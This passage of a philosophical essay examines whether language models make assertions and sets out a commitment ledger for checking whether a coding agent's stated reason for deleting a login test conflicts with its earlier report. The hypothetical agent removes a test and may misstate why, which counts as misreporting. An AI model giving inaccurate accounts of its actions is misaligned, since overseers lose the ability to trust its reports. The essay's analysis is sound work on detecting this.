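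As Williams and Bayne summarise the argument, sanctioning a speaker requires that people keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users notice how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings arguably makes a model sensitive to such judgements. But losing credibility is bad only for something with interests. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests would probably require being conscious or caring about something, and they see little reason to think that current models meet either condition. They compare the model to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. The thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints, but it still isn't asserting that the room is at 20 degrees.

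The thermometer example shows that responding to criticism isn't enough for assertion. It is less clear that the speaker must also be open to harm. A man on his deathbed can lie, although he won't live to suffer any loss of credibility. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is still the sort of being people can sanction, which is what they require. Marsili's accountability condition is weaker, since it requires only that others be permitted to criticise the speaker. Someone who accepts it would need a separate argument that criticising a model is out of place.

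Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, make such an argument, starting from Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for justifying it to others. They argue that only moral agents can bear responsibility, and that machines are not moral agents. They conclude that machines can't make assertions or give reasons, and that a machine's outputs justify a belief only when some person accepts responsibility for them. Sparrow and Flenady themselves hold that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse, and that we couldn't distinguish remorse from its imitation in something without an expressive face and body. They note that the argument works just as well for readers who deny machines moral agency on other grounds.

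Sparrow and Flenady illustrate the conclusion with Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a photocell. But the parrot hasn't claimed anything, because it doesn't treat "red" as ruling out "green" or as having any other consequences. Sparrow and Flenady concede that ChatGPT could already state many of these consequences, but they say it couldn't stop at a red light.

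Coding agents have since weakened that contrast. If an agent reports that only the login test covers password expiry, it can act on its report by leaving the test alone, and deleting the test would conflict with what it wrote. The claim about responsibility is harder to answer, but it assumes that responsibility for a statement is a kind of moral responsibility. A teacher can require a pupil to correct or defend a wrong answer without deciding whether the pupil is a full moral agent. Sparrow and Flenady reply in effect that responsibility for statements can't be separated from moral responsibility, because making a judgement is an action and people blame one another for careless judgements much as they do for careless actions.

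In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), Almotahari argues from what listeners would owe a model if it were a genuine partner in conversation:

1. A cooperative speaker has *discursive respect*, a disposition to give the listener's conversational goal its proper weight and to act accordingly.
2. Present-day models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
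4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way people do when an assertion goes well.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day models can't assert.

Almotahari defends step 2 by appealing to fairness. In a joint project, someone who benefits from a partner's respect without returning it is free riding. So if a model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. But a user who closes the browser tab while a model is answering owes it nothing, unlike a person who walks off while a friend is mid-sentence, who owes the friend an explanation. Almotahari concludes that the model had no respect for the user. One possible explanation is that a model can't be made to feel belittled.

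This argument seems too quick. Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to weigh someone's goal properly and act on it, and that definition doesn't require whoever has the disposition to be vulnerable. Perhaps a model could take full account of what the programmer wants to know and still be owed nothing, because it has no interests for the programmer to neglect. Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a narrow, technical sense. Very young children don't assert in that sense either, though Almotahari accepts calling some of what they say "assertions" in ordinary speech. The programmer could therefore accept all six steps and still wonder whether the agent is answerable for its report in some more ordinary way.

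### Toddlers, users and principals

Williams and Bayne think the question "Does it assert or not?" has misled both sides. When a toddler answers "zoo!" to the question of what she did today, she is doing something like telling her parents that she went to the zoo. But she only partly understands her words, has little idea of what her listeners know, and isn't sensitive to her reputation in the way adults are. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion* and hold that current chatbots do it too, though with different strengths and weaknesses. For example, a chatbot may grasp many concepts more firmly than a toddler does. Williams and Bayne also respond to the comparison with a thermometer, which can't defend or explain a reading, or switch between stating, asking and pretending. If someone added all of those abilities, they say, it would be less obvious that the thermometer wasn't even a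 proto-asserter.

The abilities behind assertion plausibly develop by degrees, but it is less obvious that obligations do. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act "in part", which makes sense on a commitment account, since the programmer either is entitled to a retraction or isn't. A parent who says "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros" is teaching the child, not demanding that she take back a false claim. A programmer who corrects the agent may be doing something similar, although the correction usually lasts only as long as it stays in the context. Calling the model's statements proto-assertions therefore describes its abilities well but leaves open what anyone may demand of it.

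Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that users can't help making such demands. Suppose a digital assistant tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, but that is the time in Hong Kong. When the user complains, the assistant apologises and promises to be more careful. People have no words for this exchange except "statement", "apology" and "promise", which all imply that the speaker owes something to this particular listener. Blaming the manufacturer would leave out this obligation. Löhr prefers to broaden our notion of responsibility to include chatbots. The alternative is to say that chatbots do not really speak, which would leave us with no language for what they do.

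Something isn't appropriate just because people can't help doing it. Almotahari mentions video-game players who feel uncomfortable about mistreating a virtual dog, although they know it isn't a dog, and suggests that people are polite to chatbots for a similar reason. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats the whole practice as make-believe, but holds that users can still learn things about the world from it.

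A follower of Brandom might take Löhr's observation more seriously, because Brandom thinks that people have commitments only by treating one another as having them. But this treatment must be mutual. Sparrow and Flenady use Brandom's example of a good chess player, who has that status only if others recognise it and the player accepts their authority to judge. Users do treat models as having commitments, but it is much less clear whether a model accepts its users' authority or merely tends to give in to them.

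Another reply is that a person or company makes the assertion through the model, which is called *proxy assertion*. Philip Nickel's example is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour and is responsible for what she says. Green and Michel describe a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for every fine it issues.

In most conversations with a chatbot, however, nobody has the father's role. The company hasn't seen the answer, let alone endorsed it. Butlin and Viebahn add a dilemma, which Williams and Bayne retell. If a proxy reads from a script, only the person who sent it asserts anything. If the proxy can choose what to say, it is making its own assertions about what the sender thinks, and it needs all the abilities that ordinary asserters need.

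Proxy assertion does fit some of what coding agents write. A programmer who submits an agent's pull request under their own name can compare the description with the changes, and is answerable if the two don't match. But proxy assertion fits stated reasons badly. To vouch for "I removed the login test because it duplicated another one", the programmer would have to know the agent's motive, which is what they were trying to find out. The model's developer could at most vouch for its explanations in general. Sparrow and Flenady would accept this from a qualified person who had observed over time that the outputs were reliable, but no one could observe that about stated reasons without some way of checking them.

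### Moore's paradox

Some evidence about models' grasp of assertion comes from a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since people often don't believe it is raining when it is, but nobody can sensibly assert it. On the belief account, asserting it is absurd because the speaker represents herself as believing that it is raining and then says that she doesn't. If so, the absurdity should disappear when the speaker isn't asserting the first half.

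*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to such sentences in this way. The researchers used 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", with 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model ran once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The researchers told each model that a speaker called Robin had sincerely made a statement, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Robin's statement was Moorean ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), coherent ("…but that's okay") or contradictory ("…but it isn't").

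Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them. Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning was the exception. Paraphrasing the second half of the Moorean sentences or inserting other material generally did not make them more acceptable, so the models hadn't simply memorised a form of words.

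The next test used the same sentence in a different situation. A teacher asks each pupil to read aloud the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The remark makes sense here because Robin is reading the first half aloud rather than asserting it. The models accepted it more often than when Robin asserted the whole sentence, by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with reasoning off. The classroom setting alone does not explain this increase. It raised acceptance of the coherent sentences by only 6 points with reasoning on and 15 with reasoning off. For "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half Robin wasn't reading, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning on and rose by 10 with reasoning off.

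A model could get these answers right by working out what state of mind would lead Robin to speak that way, or by remembering what philosophers say about such sentences. To distinguish the two, Zheng and colleagues used a standard model of communication in which a listener reasons about a speaker,

$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s).$$

Here $S(u \mid s)$ is the probability that a speaker in state $s$ would say $u$, $P(s)$ is the prior probability of that state, and $L(s \mid u)$ is the probability the listener assigns to $s$ after hearing $u$. If a model judges sentences this way, it should attribute the Moorean sentence only to speakers it predicts would say it. The researchers asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in each of 12 states and, separately, how likely she was to be in each state given what she had said.

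The two sets of answers often disagreed. In one case, Robin has good evidence, such as inspection results, that a glass skywalk is safe, but believes that it isn't. Most of the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" and predicted that she would say it wasn't safe. This suggests that they treated speakers as asserting what they believe even against their evidence. Yet when interpreting the Moorean sentence, the same models allowed that the speaker could be in Robin's position. Models made such errors in between 2% and 34% of the states where they had ruled out the speaker saying the sentence, depending on the model family, and in between 27% and 58% with reasoning on. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting gave matching answers for every state. The Qwen models and Haiku also mentioned Moore by name in more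 than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a recalled rule about the paradox, though they warn that the traces may not reflect how the models reached their judgements.

The reading-aloud result supports Williams and Bayne's claim that models partly grasp what assertion requires. It does not show that the models themselves assert anything, because the speaker in every test was Robin. A model could know the rules of assertion without being subject to them, as someone watching football can know the offside rule. The mismatch does not show that models cannot assert, either. People may also recognise that a sentence sounds absurd without working out who would say it, and fluent speakers rarely know the rules they follow. Larger proprietary models might also do better on the tests.

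A more relevant experiment would use the models' own statements. The coding agent would produce a Moorean sentence if it said, "I removed the login test because it duplicated another one, but I don't believe it did." Researchers could test whether agents avoid such combinations when the two halves are many steps apart, and whether they withdraw one half when somebody points out the problem. Success would show that the agent behaves as an asserter should, but Butlin and Viebahn would still deny that anyone could sanction it.

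### Contradiction without a speaker

The dispute may not matter for some purposes, such as checking whether two statements conflict. If one pupil's worksheet contains the sentence "The side gate is closed" and another's contains "The side gate is open", the two sentences can't both be true of the same gate at the same time, even though neither pupil has asserted anything. The agent's report about password expiry and its later reply can conflict in the same way, and the programmer can notice this without deciding whether the agent has beliefs, interests or obligations.

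This weaker premise still requires the sentences to mean something, and some philosophers deny that a model's outputs do. Sparrow and Flenady hold that the outputs lack any conceptual content, while Mallory holds that they are meaningful only within the make-believe. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues for the claim in its title. But the programmer can read the outputs as English sentences whether or not the model means anything by them. If ants happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would have said nothing, but a reader could still look up whether the English sentence was true.

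Reading the outputs this way is harder when the wording is vague. If a colleague says that one test "duplicated" another, the programmer can ask what she meant, and her intention helps to settle whether she has contradicted herself. If the agent meant nothing by the word, asking it to clarify only produces another sentence. The programmer then has to choose a reading from the context, and some apparent contradictions will depend on that choice.

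Comparing contents also leaves out much of what people care about when someone contradicts herself. They can blame a colleague for a false report, but if nobody asserted a false sentence, there is nobody to blame, except perhaps a person who vouched for it. They can trust a colleague by taking her word for something, but they can rely on the agent only because it has been accurate in the past, as they would rely on a thermometer.

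The duty to retract also disappears. A colleague who has made two incompatible claims has to give one up or explain how both can be true. The agent might write "I was wrong about the login test", which may be useful, but the programmer was not entitled to that correction. If the agent kept repeating both sentences, the programmer could say that one was false, but not that the agent had failed to meet an obligation to them.

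## When a stated reason conflicts with an assertion

The agent's reply, "I removed the login test because it duplicated another one," is harder to check than its report about password expiry because the reply contains several claims. An earlier statement may contradict one claim but not the others.

### The claims in "I did A because p"

Besides reporting that they did A, the speaker can use the sentence to claim that p is true, that p counts in favour of A, and that p is what moved them to do A. Someone who asks whether a reason is correct might be asking about any one of these three claims.

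The second claim also has a weaker version, that the stated reason looked like a reason to the agent at the time. Someone who says, "I shouted at him because he was late, though that was no reason to shout," gives her motivating reason and denies that it was a good one, but she seems to admit that it looked like a reason when she shouted. Davidson thought that anyone who acts for a reason sees something to be said for the action. Kieran Setiya denies this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Warren Quinn's that challenges his denial. A man turns on a radio just because he is disposed to, and sees nothing good about doing so. He doesn't seem to be acting for a reason at all. The coding agent's reply would be just as puzzling if the agent had never seen anything in favour of removing duplicates. Since the agent defended the deletion by citing duplication and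 didn't disown that defence, the programmer can reasonably take it to be making the stronger claim that duplication really was a reason.

### Whether "because" requires truth

Desdemona was faithful, so it would be wrong to say that Othello killed her because she was unfaithful. Most philosophers conclude that "because" is *factive*, meaning that "A because B" is true only if B is true.

Jonathan Dancy disagreed in 2000, holding that one can always explain an action by giving the agent's reason, even when the agent was mistaken. On this view, the explanation of why a man took his umbrella may be that it was raining, even though it wasn't. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers found this unacceptable, and that Dancy gave it up in 2014. He now says the explanation is that the man *acted for the reason that* it was raining,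 which can be true even if it wasn't raining. So he can still say, "His reason was that it was raining, but he was mistaken."

Maria Alvarez thinks that the man had only an apparent reason. Peter Unger's observation that it sounds inconsistent to say "His reason was that the shop was about to close, but it wasn't about to close" supports her view. "He believed it was about to close, but it wasn't" sounds fine. People also take such statements back. If Lisa's friends say that her reason for going to a party is that James will be there, and then learn that he won't, they say instead that she thinks he will.

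However, Othello certainly treated Desdemona's infidelity as a reason, and he could use it as a premise in deciding what to do. The encyclopedia suggests that the dispute depends on which role of reasons is central. A falsehood can't explain an action or make it right, but it can be a premise in someone's reasoning. Drake (2017), in *Motivating Reason to Slow the Factive Turn in Epistemology*, argues that either motivating and normative reasons must both be true or neither kind has to be. If people can act rationally on the basis of a falsehood, then some good reasons must be falsehoods too. Anyone who agrees with Dancy about Othello but holds that normative reasons are facts would have to answer this argument.

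The programmer doesn't have to settle the dispute, because Dancy and Alvarez have agreed since 2014 that an explanation using "because" is true only if what follows "because" is true. So the agent is claiming in its reply that the login test duplicated another one. "My reason was that it duplicated another one" would be less clear, since Dancy thinks this could be true even if the test duplicated nothing. If the agent said "Because I *thought* it duplicated another one", it would be claiming only that it believed this.

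Some philosophers think that acting because of a fact requires knowing it. In John Hyman's example, a gambler bets heavily on a hunch that the horse Pegasus will win. Even if Pegasus wins, the gambler was lucky and wasn't guided by that fact. By the same reasoning, if an agent removed the login test after guessing from a file name that it was a duplicate, the agent didn't act because of that fact, even if the guess was right. Against this view, Dustin Locke describes a man driving through countryside full of fake barns who happens to see a real one and drives towards it. Most philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn, yet he seems to be guided by the fact that it is one. Because of cases like this, it is safer to read the reply as claiming only that the test was a duplicate, not that the agent knew it was.

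Tense also matters. Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, distinguishes giving a reason for what one is about to do from explaining something one has done. Mary is packing and says, "I'm going to London because John is there." If she learns that a friend mistook another man for John, she unpacks. It would be very odd for her to keep packing and wonder what else might explain her trip. But suppose she had said, after a neuroscience lecture, that she was going because certain neurons had fired. If she learned that they hadn't, she would still go, and would look for another explanation. Freitag concludes that in the first case Mary is expressing an intention and the belief on which she bases it, rather than reporting an explanation.

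Freitag treats past-tense statements, such as "I went to London because John was there", as reports. The agent's reply to the programmer is therefore a report. If the test turns out not to be a duplicate, the agent has to find another explanation for the deletion it has already made. If the agent writes the same reason in its chain of thought before deleting the test, and then discovers that the test is not a duplicate, it should stop. Freitag also notes that Mary can say "Probably I'm going because my neurons fired", but can't put "probably" in front of her own reason for going. A coding agent that wrote "I'm probably about to delete this because it's a duplicate" would be describing its action as an onlooker would.

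### Keeping score

The duty to defend a claim is part of a larger practice that Brandom describes. A speaker who asserts something has a *commitment* to it, and reasons, which are further assertions, can *entitle* the speaker to that commitment. Everyone in a conversation keeps score of everyone else's commitments and entitlements.

*Making "Reasons" Explicit* (Laurier 2009) describes three ways commitments affect one another. First, some commitments bring others with them. For example, anyone committed to the sky's being red is also committed to its not being blue. Second, entitlement can pass from one claim to another. Third, two commitments are *incompatible* if having one prevents a speaker from being entitled to the other. People often have incompatible commitments, but they can't be entitled to both.

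What follows from a claim depends on what else is on the score. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad retells Brandom's example of a berry that somebody says is red. If it is a raspberry, it is probably ripe, but if it is a blackberry, it is unripe. Speakers can therefore be committed to things they have never said and wouldn't recognise. Brandom distinguishes these *consequential* commitments from the ones a speaker acknowledges.

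Brandom thinks speakers are entitled to their claims by default until somebody challenges them, and that the challenger may need a reason too. Otherwise every justification would need another one. Ball, in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, objects that a speaker may be entitled to a claim and still have nothing more to say for it. Someone who says there is a goldfinch in the yard can add that she sees it, but she may have no further evidence if that is challenged too. Ball thinks she is entitled to her claim because she knows it. A coding agent that has just read a file is in a similar position, except that the programmer can usually find the file in the log.

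### From claims to actions

A commitment can also be to *do* something. Brandom (1998), in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, describes practical reasoning as a step from claims to such a commitment. An example is "Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella." Here "shall" expresses an intention, whereas "will" would make a prediction. For the coding agent, the step would be "The login test duplicates another one, so I shall remove it."

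Davidson would say that the umbrella inference leaves out a premise, the desire to stay dry, because it fails for someone who wants to sing and dance in the rain. Brandom replies that ordinary inferences often fail when a premise is added, and that this doesn't make them incomplete. A dry, well-made match will light if someone strikes it, but not if it is in a very strong electromagnetic field. With a Faraday cage around it, it will light even in that field, unless somebody has also pumped the oxygen out of the room. Nobody could list all the exceptions in advance, and the first inference was fine without them.

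On Brandom's view, to say that one wants to stay dry is to endorse a pattern of inferences, from facts about keeping dry to doing what keeps one dry. Similarly, the rule that bank employees wear neckties supports the step from "I am a bank employee going to work" to "I shall wear a necktie", whatever the employee happens to want. Saying that duplication counts in favour of removing a test likewise endorses the step from "this test is a duplicate" to "I shall remove it". The programmer can therefore look for earlier statements that reject the *step*, as well as for ones that reject the premise. (Endorsing a step of this kind also has consequences for similar cases.)

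For Brandom, an agent acts *intentionally* if its action carries out, or itself expresses, a commitment to act. It acts *with* reasons if it is entitled to that commitment, and *for* reasons if proper reasoning brought the commitment about. An agent can show that it acted with reasons by giving good reasoning afterwards, even if that reasoning did not occur before the action. A reason that the agent thought of only when the programmer asked could therefore support the first two claims in its reply, but not the claim about what led it to act.

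Actions also differ from beliefs in how people can defend them. *On the Asymmetry between Practical and Doxastic Discursive Commitments* (2014), a blog essay, discusses a passage about this in Brandom's *Making It Explicit*. In the essay's example, Don says there is a dog dish in the kitchen. When Chris asks how he knows, Don answers that Dan has just come from there and said so, which passes the job of justifying the claim to Dan. Brandom thinks nobody can defend an action this way, because what people have reason to do depends partly on what they want and need. For example, one person's digestion may give them a reason to avoid peppers without giving anyone else a reason to.

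The essay objects that "She said I could" looks very much like a defence by testimony. Brandom answers that commands and permissions are additions to the basic practice of giving reasons. They also don't spread the way claims do. Anyone can repeat what Dan said about the dog dish, but a pupil who has the teacher's permission to go to the toilet can't pass it on to a friend.

This matters more for coding agents than for most speakers because agents work from instructions. An agent that removes a login test might say the test is a duplicate, and defend that claim by citing a comment another developer left in the file. It might also say that the user asked it to tidy the tests, which explains why it was editing them at all. Neither answer explains why it removed the login test in particular, unless the agent also accepts that being a duplicate is a reason to remove a test.

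### Whether commitments are obligations

Brandom presents commitment and entitlement as counterparts of obligation and permission. Laurier objects that people who are obliged to do something are also permitted to do it, whereas a speaker who makes a claim without grounds is committed to it without being entitled to it. Commitments don't seem to supply reasons either. If someone is committed to killing a neighbour, because they said they would or because it is the only way to achieve some goal, it doesn't follow that they have a reason to do it. Laurier therefore doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. Ball takes nearly the opposite view, that people who commit themselves to a claim take on an obligation to ensure that it is true, which they meet by knowing it.

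Laurier's objection is serious for Brandom, who wants to explain what sentences mean in terms of commitment and entitlement. It is much less serious for the programmer's project, which only requires that some statements follow from others and that some exclude others. The programmer can record that the agent is committed to two incompatible claims without implying that the agent ought to do anything about it, which would depend on whether a model can have obligations. Laurier suggests relating what speakers are entitled to with the commitments they *acknowledge*. For the programmer, this makes it sensible to record what the agent said separately from what follows from it.

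### A definition of conflict

Let $R$ be the stated reason "I did A because p", and let $C(R)$ be the claims it carries. Let $S$ be the set of assertions to compare it with, and $B$ the background that the programmer takes for granted, such as the meaning of "duplicate". Then $R$ conflicts with $S$ when

$$S \cup B \ \text{and}\ C(R) \cup B \ \text{are each compatible, but}\ C(R) \cup S \cup B \ \text{is not.}$$

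This means a speaker could be entitled to the earlier assertions or to the stated reason, but not to both. The definition requires $S$ to be compatible with the background so that nobody blames the stated reason for a contradiction that was already there. It requires the same of $C(R)$ because a reason that contradicts itself is faulty whatever else the agent has said. If the agent disowns one of the three claims, for example by saying "which was no reason to delete it", the programmer removes that claim from $C(R)$.

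A stated reason is merely *unsupported* when nothing in $S$ entitles the agent to one of its claims or excludes that claim.

### The deleted test as a ledger

The programmer can now record the session line by line. The background assumptions are that one test duplicates a second only if the second checks everything the first does, and that nobody changed the tests between the report and the deletion.

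| Line | What the agent wrote or did | What goes on the ledger | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Only the login test covers password expiry." | No other test covers password expiry. | Entitled, because the agent had read the files |
| 2 | Nothing (this follows from line 1 and the background) | The login test duplicates no other test. | As good as line 1 |
| 3 | Issued the delete command | A commitment to removing the login test | No reason given yet |
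| 4a | "…it duplicated another one" | The login test duplicated another test. | Incompatible with line 2 |
| 4b | "…because…" | Duplication counts in favour of removing it. | No conflict |
| 4c | "I removed the login test because…" | Duplication is what moved the agent. | No separate conflict, but in doubt |

Line 2 conflicts with line 4a, but the agent never wrote line 2. It is a consequential commitment, and it disappears if the programmer uses a looser meaning of "duplicate". Line 4b is unaffected, since duplication may be an excellent reason to remove tests that are duplicates. Line 4c is harder to assess. Duplication can't have moved the agent if there was none, but a mistaken belief in it could have. Line 1 is some evidence that the agent didn't hold that belief, because shortly before the deletion it had reported something that ruled out duplication. It could still have changed its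 mind without saying so.

This is a *denied premise*. Suppose instead that line 1 were missing and the agent had never said what any test covered. The programmer could then ask, "Which test did it duplicate?" If the agent named one, the programmer could check the answer against the files. If it couldn't name one, the premise would be unsupported, and the agent would no longer be entitled to its reply, though it wouldn't have contradicted anything it had said.

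Suppose the login test really did duplicate another test, but the agent had written in its plan, "This bank wants two independent tests for every login rule, so duplication is no reason to remove one." That statement is a *denied relevance*. It is consistent with 4a but conflicts with 4b. If the agent had written only "Duplicate tests are a useful safeguard", there would be no conflict, because there can be reasons both for and against removing a test. If it had said nothing about the value of duplicates, 4b would merely be unsupported. Stating only the bank's rule would be an intermediate case. Someone who accepts the rule can't conclude "so I shall remove the test", but could still say that duplication is some reason to remove one, because duplicated tests take time to run.

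Finally, suppose the agent had written just before the deletion, "I'm removing the login test because it keeps failing." This is a *rival account* of why it acted, but it doesn't conflict with 4c, because people often act for more than one reason. The two would conflict if the agent had ruled out duplication, for example by writing, "The failures are the only reason I'm removing it." If the log before the deletion contained nothing about the agent's reasons, 4c would be unsupported but not contradicted, because agents don't write down everything that influences them.

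A rival account can be suspicious even if it doesn't rule out duplication. If a colleague mentioned only a test's failures before deleting it and only the duplication afterwards, you would naturally wonder why. The ledger shows that the two statements are compatible, so the programmer needs other evidence to decide between them.

### Repairs

Brandom follows Kant in thinking that anyone who makes a judgement takes on the task of fitting it together with their other judgements into a rational whole. On this view, someone whose commitments conflict has to reconcile them. The agent could resolve the conflict between lines 2 and 4a by withdrawing the report, withdrawing the reason, or drawing a distinction that lets it keep both.

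The agent might withdraw its report by writing, "I was wrong about password expiry. The session test covers it too." According to Ball, a retraction cancels a commitment from that moment on but doesn't change the fact that the speaker had it. So the agent no longer has incompatible commitments, but when it issued the delete command, it was still committed to the claim that no other test covered password expiry. The programmer should ask when the agent discovered the mistake. If the log shows it rereading the session test just before the deletion, the reply becomes more believable. If it reread the session test only after the programmer's question, it has found a good reason for the deletion, but it can't have acted for that reason unless it already believed, contrary to its report, that the deleted test was a duplicate.

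The agent can withdraw the reason in several ways. If it says "I thought it duplicated another one, but it didn't", it gives up 4a but keeps a claim about its belief. If it says "It didn't duplicate anything, and I don't know why I removed it", it gives up both 4a and 4c. It might also offer a new reason, such as the failures. A new reason involves all three claims again, so the programmer has to open new lines for it. It would be a mistake to accept the new reason just because it conflicts with nothing, since the same would be true of almost any reason the agent hasn't yet discussed.

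If the agent withdraws 4a before deleting the test, it should also drop its plan to delete the test. Otherwise its statements will be consistent, but it will no longer have the reason it gave for the deletion.

Sometimes the agent can remove the conflict by clarifying what it meant. It might say that by "duplicated" it meant that another test went through the same login steps, although that test didn't check password expiry. Lines 1 and 4a would then be compatible. But 4b would be weaker, because a test that repeats another's steps and also checks something new is much less obviously worth deleting.

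Distinctions are easy to invent, so the programmer should ask what else a distinction would imply. If "duplicated" meant "went through the same steps", the agent should be willing to use the word that way about other tests in the session. If it had earlier called two tests "separate" although they went through the same steps, the new meaning would conflict with that earlier statement.

### Whose assertions count

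The definition lets the programmer choose $S$. The obvious choice is everything the agent has asserted in the same conversation. This needs some care, because a chain of thought also contains guesses and suppositions. If the agent writes "Maybe the login test duplicates the session test", that claim belongs in $S$ only if the agent later concludes that it is true.

Statements from other sessions are harder to judge. Suppose the same model, working for the same programmer the day before, had written that duplicated tests should never be removed. If the software saves notes between sessions, and the agent reads yesterday's note before it starts, we have good reason to treat the two sessions as one speaker. Without such notes, the agent has no access to the statement it would have to withdraw. The two sessions are then more like two employees of the same firm, whose statements may conflict without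 either contradicting themselves.

A programmer can also run the same prompt several times and get different answers, called *samples*. Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that models may refer to things successfully and still make false or unstable claims about them. Two samples might both be about the login test but conflict on whether another test covers password expiry. At least one of them is wrong, even though neither conversation contains a contradiction.

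Disagreement between samples affects entitlement more than compatibility. Brandom allows that a speaker's reliability can entitle them to a report, even if they don't know they are reliable. If half of the samples contain the claim that the login test is the only one covering password expiry and half contain its denial, the model isn't a reliable reporter on that question. The programmer then has less reason to accept line 1, even though none of the original agent's statements conflict with it.

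How much the choice of speaker matters also depends on which of the three claims is in question. The claim that the login test duplicated another one is about the files, so if anyone has said the opposite about the same version of those files, one of the two statements is false. The claim that duplication counts in favour of removal depends partly on the agent's aims, and Brandom's remark about peppers applies. An agent told to keep every test can reject duplication as a reason without contradicting an agent told to make the tests run faster. The claim about what moved the agent is only about that agent's deletion of the test. If another sample deletes the login test and says it did so because of the failures, it is explaining its own deletion, so both samples could be correct.

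Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, would say that no choice of $S$ makes the model a speaker. On his view, only the human in a conversation with a model keeps score. People assess the model's outputs, but it undertakes no commitments. To have commitments, it would need a position in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements. He says no behavioural evidence could show that a model has such a position, but he leaves open whether future institutions might give it one.

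This seems too strong as a claim about evidence. How people treat a speaker and how the speaker responds surely help make up such a position, and both are observable. But if Fenoglio is right, the programmer can still use the ledger to record which outputs can be true together. The programmer would group outputs based on what they want to find out, and "the agent contradicted itself" would be shorthand for saying that the outputs in a group can't all be true together.

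### Muhammad's test of one Claude answer

Muhammad tested whether a model keeps and revises its commitments as Brandom's account requires. In November 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He read the answer as committing the model to four claims: that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies, that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", that they also carry risks such as dependency, and that regulation is therefore better than a ban. He then gave the model two more prompts and treated all three replies as coming from one speaker, because chatbots are presented to users that way.

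One prompt made the model reconsider its answer using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model replied that these concerns strengthened the case for regulation but didn't fundamentally change its view of bans. It compared AI companions with social media, gaming and dating apps, which governments regulate without banning. Muhammad thinks the model's new claims weaken its earlier ones more than its reply suggests. If companies are exploiting lonely people, it is less clear that those people are choosing freely, and the comparison with social media doesn't explain why exploitation calls for regulation instead of a ban.

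The other prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions significantly increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that this "would create significant tension with my earlier claims". It said that a ban would be easier to defend if the harms were severe, widespread and not offset by any benefits. But it never said that its claim about comfort had been false, and it kept treating the studies as hypothetical. Muhammad concludes that the model described how someone ought to revise their view without clearly revising its own. He warns institutions not to treat such explanations as if somebody were answerable for them.

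It isn't obvious that the model should have withdrawn its claim. A companion could comfort people in the evening and still leave them lonelier after a year, so the studies would be compatible with "genuine comfort" in the ordinary sense. Muhammad sees a conflict because he takes the phrase to imply that the companions do some users good overall. That reading is a background assumption, and the model might have rejected it. The model's caution about the studies is also hard to interpret. Someone who hears of unnamed studies in the middle of an argument may reasonably reply, "If that's right, I'd have to think again."

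Muhammad concedes that his test is narrow and his standard strict, and that people often forget what they said or smooth over a reversal with talk of "nuance". He didn't put the same prompts to people, so it is hard to tell whether they would have done better than the model. One conversation is also little evidence of how often the model fails to withdraw a claim. Even if it were a random draw from many such conversations, one failure in one trial would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The test also concerned reasons for a policy. The model hadn't taken any action, so it couldn't have given the wrong motive for one.

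## Whether decisions follow from the reasons stated before them

Suppose the coding agent writes, "The login test duplicates the session test, and duplicates should go. Decision: remove the login test," and then issues the delete command. An observer can check whether the decision follows from the reasons and whether the command carries out the decision. The first check could fail, for example, if the agent has also written that this project keeps its duplicates, and the second if the command deletes the session test instead. An agent could carry out every decision it states and still derive those decisions badly from its reasons, so it helps to measure the two steps separately.

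### Stated decisions at the poker table

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this in Texas Hold'em poker, where a program can work out a sensible move to compare with the model's. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands against three copies of itself, with chip counts reset before each hand.

A poker player facing a bet can compare two numbers. *Equity* is roughly the player's chance of winning the pot. *Pot odds* are the cost of calling (matching the bet) as a share of the pot after the call,

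$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{call}}{\text{pot} + \text{call}}.$$

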